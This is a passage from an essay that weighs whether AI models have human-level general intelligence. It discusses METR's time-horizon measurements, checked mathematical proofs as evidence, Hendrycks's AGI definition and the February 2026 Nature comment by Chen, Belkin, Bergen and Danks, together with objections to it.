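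METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses longer tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about one hour in March 2025. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR uses only tasks it can score, so the figure does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

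A checked result proves that somebody or something did the task. This answers Hayes and Ford's complaint that a pass may only show the interrogator was not clever enough, because a mathematician's gullibility doesn't affect whether a counterexample is correct. If the problem was previously unsolved, the result also rules out the simplest version of Block's machine, because nobody could have stored the answer in advance.

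But a correct proof does not show how a system found it or whether the system's methods would work on other problems, just as a network's accurate predictions of orbits did not show that it had learned Newton's law. A proof also does not show how much experience the system needed. A human who refuted the Jacobian conjecture would have read a tiny fraction of what Fable has. If intelligence is efficient learning, as Chollet holds, the same proof is stronger evidence of intelligence in that person than in Fable.

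One achievement is also a poor guide to others. We would expect a person who made that discovery to remember last week's conversation, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' exam and none for storing memories. Evidence of breadth has to come from many different tasks, and it has become much stronger. A collection of tricks for known questions would not get far on new tasks that take a skilled person a day. If models keep succeeding at tasks their developers did not prepare them for, it becomes less and less believable that they have only acquired one skill at a time.

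### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment. Johnson, writing for the University of California, says that *Nature* invited the comment, which came out of a year of discussion between people in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science.

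They assume that humans have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. No single person is good at everything, so it would be unfair to require that of a machine. They conclude that once we make fair comparisons and stop judging everything by human peculiarities, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They also complain about sceptics who respond to every success by predicting failure at something slightly harder.

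A passage that Briefly reprints under the comment's title lists their evidence: GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in Jones and Bergen's test, readers' preference for literary texts by language models over ones by expert writers, gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, work with leading mathematicians on proving theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments have confirmed.

The 73% result is the weakest evidence, since Jones and Bergen doubt that their test measures intelligence directly. Readers' preferences depend on who the readers are. The proofs and the confirmed hypotheses are far better evidence, and results since February have strengthened that part of the case. The complaint that sceptics retreat is fair when aimed at people who raise the standard only after a machine has met it. It is less fair to Chollet, who published his definition and the weaknesses of his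 test before any machine did well on it, and had already proposed replacing its format.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post from the same month, objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because people use "AGI" to mean several things. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining it as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit. They reject that definition because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. By their own definition, GPT-5 was only 57% of the way to AGI in October 2025, about four months before Chen and colleagues answered yes. The two groups agree on most of what the models could do. They disagree about whether something that does a great deal but can't form lasting memories is generally intelligent, and more benchmark scores will not settle that.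 The blogger came to think that the question itself was a bigger problem than the answer.

Another objection is that the comment treats both people and language models as black boxes to be judged by their output. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence, whereas engineers designed language models and know that they work by predicting text. This is a good reason not to assume that the same output has the same cause. But we can know that a model learned by predicting text without knowing what it had to learn in order to predict well. For instance, Claude adds 36 and 59 using a method that nobody designed.
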